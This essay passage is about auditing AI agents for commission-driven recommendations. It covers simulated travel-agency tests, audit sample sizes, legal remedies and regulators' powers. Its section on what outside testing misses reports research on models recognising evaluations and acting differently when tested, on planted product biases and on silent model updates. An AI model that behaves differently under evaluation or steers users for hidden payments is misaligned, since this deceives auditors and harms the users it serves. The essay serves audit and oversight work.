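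Small errors in scoring can reverse the result. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat this work, one of their settings cut off the scoring model before it output a verdict, and they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7% when they expected about 65%. Another error put the rate of hidden sponsorship at 3%, compared with about 96% in the original. A company could make the same mistakes and honestly report that its assistant was clean. Auditors should publish their code and check a sample of the scores by hand.

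The hardest step for an outsider is changing the commission, because only the operator can switch the payment off. An outsider has to compare the agent's behavior before and after a change they don't control, such as the start or end of a payment deal. These comparisons are weaker because other things may have changed at the same time.

### TourMart: a test of AI travel agents

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) presents a similar test for online travel agencies, which earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. These agencies usually measure the share of customers who book, but Liu points out that this share rises whether an assistant finds people a better trip or talks them into a worse one.

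Liu created small artificial markets, each with three to six travellers and six to ten packages of flights and hotels. A small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family played the agency, with instructions to maximise commission. Another model played the traveller and read two messages about the same package. One was the agency's sales message, and the other was a plain template that gave the price, the commission rate and any extras. The traveller model scored each message on how well the package seemed to fit, how far it trusted the message, and how risky and how urgent the purchase felt. A fixed formula then turned the scores into money:

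message effect = budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The formula capped this effect at 5% of the traveller's budget. The traveller accepted the package if its value minus its price, plus the message effect, reached a set threshold. For someone with a $2,000 budget, a message that raised the fit score by one full point added $60 to that total, which could change a close decision.

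With a larger Qwen model as the traveller, the acceptance rate was 56.6% after the sales message and 49.0% after the plain one, a difference of 7.7 percentage points across 143 pairs. The decision differed in 13 pairs, and in 12 of them the traveller refused after the plain message but accepted after the sales message. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. With Meta's Llama as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points, but only five decisions changed, too few for statistical significance. Liu then tested Llama on a larger sample of 270 pairs and found a difference of 3 points, with all eight changes in the same direction (p = 0.008).

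These numbers do not measure how much any real travel site steers its customers. No humans took part, and Liu tested only travellers who were already close to the threshold, where a small push can change the decision. Liu acknowledges that matching the same data more strictly gives 409 pairs and different effect sizes. The agency model also performed badly, since by Liu's count 55.9% of its messages hedged or declined to recommend anything.

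A more basic problem is that Liu changed the whole message, not just the commission. An enthusiastic message from an agency with no financial interest might also have beaten a bare list of prices. Liu's simulator included an agency instructed to maximise travellers' welfare, and comparing its messages with those of the commission-seeking agency would have isolated the motive better. Both messages in each pair also described the same package, so the test could not detect an agency that picked the wrong package. The saver faces that danger, because the assistant may never mention fund B.

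TourMart shows that such testing can be cheap. Liu ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card, which a small regulator or a consumer group could afford.

### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose the assistant recommends fund A in 25% of conversations when it pays nothing and in 30% when it pays. To detect that difference, an auditor needs about 1,250 conversations in each group:

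(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of conversations the auditor needs.

At 50 cents each, 2,500 conversations cost $1,250, plus the cost of scoring them. If a human mystery shopper costs $150 a visit, the same test costs $375,000. The FSA reported that its shoppers made 231 visits to British banks between March and September 2012, and at that pace 2,500 visits would take more than six years. If the FSA had split those visits into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only a rise from 25% to about 42%.

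Because conversations are cheap, a test can detect much smaller effects. Detecting a rise from 25% to 26% takes about 30,000 conversations in each group, or $30,000 in total. That would be worth spending on a popular assistant. If a million savers asked it the $40,000 question, a rise of one percentage point would put 10,000 more of them into fund A, at a combined cost of about $65 million.

However, 2,500 conversations with one invented saver show only how the assistant treats that saver. Testing ten kinds of saver separately takes 25,000 conversations and costs $12,500. Running many tests also produces false alarms, since an honest assistant would fail about one test in 20 at 5% significance. The auditor should therefore repeat any test that suggests steering before accusing anyone.

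### What outside testing misses

Averages can hide what happens to particular people. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 AI-controlled accounts on the social network X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. They invented 14 personas, gave each 80 accounts, and changed one visible trait at a time (age, gender or location). Averaged over all personas, these traits made little difference to what X showed. For individual personas, significant differences appeared about twice as often as chance would predict, and some went in opposite directions. An audit that averages over savers could similarly miss an assistant that steers only those who sound unsure about charges.

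A test account also lacks the months of conversation that a real user's assistant may remember. Volunteers could share their own histories, but Morosini and colleagues note that studies with real users are expensive and hard to control.

Some products behave better when they detect a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Language models may be able to do something similar without being programmed to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

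This result measures an ability that models may not act on. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence. Knecht and colleagues found that mentioning that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so a developer could do the same. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

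The company itself may also recognise the auditor. If it knows the questions in advance, it can prepare good answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes that the company and the auditor agree on a large pool of questions, and that the auditor use a cryptographic method to collect answers without revealing which questions it picked. The company then has to give good answers across the whole pool. For a conversational agent, a simpler precaution is to use ordinary accounts and write the way real customers do.

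An audit can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the company's published safety tests. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which exact model version it used. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while changing the underlying model across ten documented releases.

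Maier and colleagues probably ran into this problem. GPT-4o recommended the expensive flight in 45% of their trials, compared with about 71% implied by the figures from Wu and colleagues. Maier's group suspects that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Outsiders can at least detect such a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to do this using only a model's answers, at a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods. An auditor can use it to decide when to repeat a test, but not to find out what the company changed.

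Incentives from training are the hardest to find. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) used text that never mentioned the soft drink Fanta to train a small model to prefer it. The model behaved almost normally on unrelated subjects. Two automated auditing programs that were not given the subject of the bias found it in 33% and 17% of their sessions. When the researchers compared the biased model with the original and amplified the differences, the detection rates rose to 100% and 67%. An auditor who already suspects a bias toward fund A has an easier job than these programs did. But the comparison requires both versions of the model, so nobody outside the company can make it for a closed commercial model.

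The money behind a biased recommendation may not come through the operator. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines paid placements that reach AI agents through other companies' tools. An operator could therefore pass an audit of its own contracts even if its agent took biased product suggestions from a supplier's tool.

### What the company's records would add

Salvi and colleagues note that auditing these systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. An auditor would learn something different about fund A from each of these records.

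| Record | What it could show | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How the assistant treated real savers, and what it left out | Users confide health, family and money problems |
| Instructions, with dates | Whether somebody told the model to favour fund A, and when | Competitors could copy the product |
| Training rewards and earlier versions of the model | Whether sales revenue shaped the model's behaviour | These are among a developer's most valuable secrets |
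| Payment contracts | Who paid, how much and for what | The terms are commercially confidential |
| Fund data that the model received | Whether fund B was ever available to it | Data suppliers may restrict access |

Without such records, a company can dispute almost any outside finding. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats an audit of Amazon by The Markup, a news organisation. The auditors trained a simple program to imitate Amazon's product rankings and found that the most important factor in the program's results was whether the product was an Amazon brand. But a different imitation can produce a different explanation, so Amazon could argue that the finding reflects the auditors' program rather than its own. *Rule of Thumb* adds that the EU's Digital Markets Act does not strictly require proof of a causal link, which makes such evidence more useful there.

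The privacy objection is strongest for conversation logs, because removing names does not always hide who is speaking. In November 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement, despite OpenAI's privacy objections. An audit for steering needs far less disclosure, because auditors could run their searches inside the company's systems and take away only counts, such as how often the assistant recommended fund A before and after the payments began. They should ask for payment contracts and instructions, which contain little or nothing about customers, before asking for logs.

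Although trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish an AI agent's instructions and training methods, it is a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. The FCA can already demand information from authorised firms and appoint an outside expert to review them at the firms' expense. The FTC can order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of wrongdoing, and in September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about their AI companions.

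Independent researchers have no such powers. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. That would make outside audits safer to run, but it would not give researchers access to any of the records in the table.

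### Operators out of reach

Good evidence is of little use if nobody can identify the operator or bring it to court. A foreign company can sell to the saver through a website, much as illegal callers already do by phone. Openly available models make this easier, because a seller can download one, train it to push fund A and run it on rented computers. The model's developer cannot switch off that copy and may not know it exists.

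The seller still has to get paid, however. Fund A's manager, the card network, the app store and the hosting company are easier to find than an anonymous operator. An authority that cannot reach the operator may still cut off its money or its customers. This will not help when an operator takes payment in cryptocurrency and keeps moving to new hosts.

### Small losses and private lawsuits

If an agent persuades 5 million shoppers to overpay by $20 each, they lose $100 million in total, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. American class actions exist for such cases, but companies can often block them with arbitration clauses, which require each customer to bring a separate claim before a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers sued over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule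 against using these clauses to block class actions.

FINRA's rules prevent brokerages from using arbitration clauses in this way, but they do not cover a chatbot company outside financial regulation. Lawyers have partly overcome such clauses by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, so the company faced about $9.5 million in fees before any of them had won.

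British law treats arbitration clauses as unfair in consumer claims of up to £5,000, but collective claims can fail for other reasons. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a privacy claim on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users, partly because there was no proof of what each user had lost. EU countries must now let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, which suits small, widespread losses better.

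Even a successful audit may not prove an individual's case. Suppose fund A's payment raises the rate at which the assistant recommends the fund from 25% to 30%. Of every 30 savers who receive the recommendation, about 25 would have received it anyway, so the payment caused roughly one recommendation in six. A regulator can penalise the company for this pattern, but a saver who has to prove that the payment probably caused their own loss would need to show that it more than doubled the rate. A claim that the advice was unsuitable avoids this difficulty, because the saver does not have to prove why the assistant gave it.

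### Regulators' capacity and proof of intent

These obstacles leave much of the work to public authorities with limited staff. The FTC had about 1,100 employees in 2021, down from more than 1,700 in the late 1970s. Also in 2021, the Supreme Court took away its main method of winning refunds for consumers directly in federal court. SEC staff examined about 15% of registered investment advisers in fiscal 2020, a rate of roughly one examination every seven years for the average adviser, while an AI agent may change several times in a month. Automated audits would help, but an agency also needs people who can design them and defend the results against a company's experts.

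Many rules do not require proof of intent. The FTC can prove that a practice was deceptive without proving that the company meant to deceive, and the SEC can bring some cases against investment advisers for negligence alone. But private investors who sue for securities fraud must prove intent or recklessness, and the FTC can win civil penalties for breaches of its rules only if the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking them.

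An instruction to favour fund A would be strong evidence of intent. If the bias came from training on sales revenue, there might be no such instruction, and everyone involved could truthfully say they never chose to promote the fund. An audit can establish knowledge instead, because a manager who reads that payments make the agent recommend fund A more often, and leaves it running, can no longer claim not to have known. This also gives companies a reason not to test, so the law should require regular audits and treat failure to carry them out as a separate breach.

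### Why software may still be easier to police

Despite these problems, AI agents could become easier to police than human advisers. Nobody can rerun a meeting between a broker and a client to see what the broker would have said without a commission, but an operator can replay the saver's conversation up to the moment of the recommendation, 1,000 times with the payment and 1,000 times without it. If the assistant recommends fund A in 80% of the replays with the payment and 10% of those without it, the payment probably caused seven in eight of the recommendations made with it. This evidence would make the saver's case much easier to prove.

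A replay works only if the operator has kept the model version, its instructions, the fund data and whatever the assistant had stored about the saver. Abraham and Bucknall show that part of this is already practical. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can confirm that a model has not changed. Ordinary operators have less reason to keep such records, which could be used against them, so a regulator would have to require them to.

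AI agents are also faster to correct than human advisers. A bank that finds 200 advisers giving bad advice has to retrain or dismiss each one, and some will return to old habits. An operator has to delete a biased instruction only once, although retraining a biased model takes longer and may create new faults. The operator should therefore repeat the audit after each correction. At 50 cents a conversation, this costs $1,250 for each kind of saver the audit covers.
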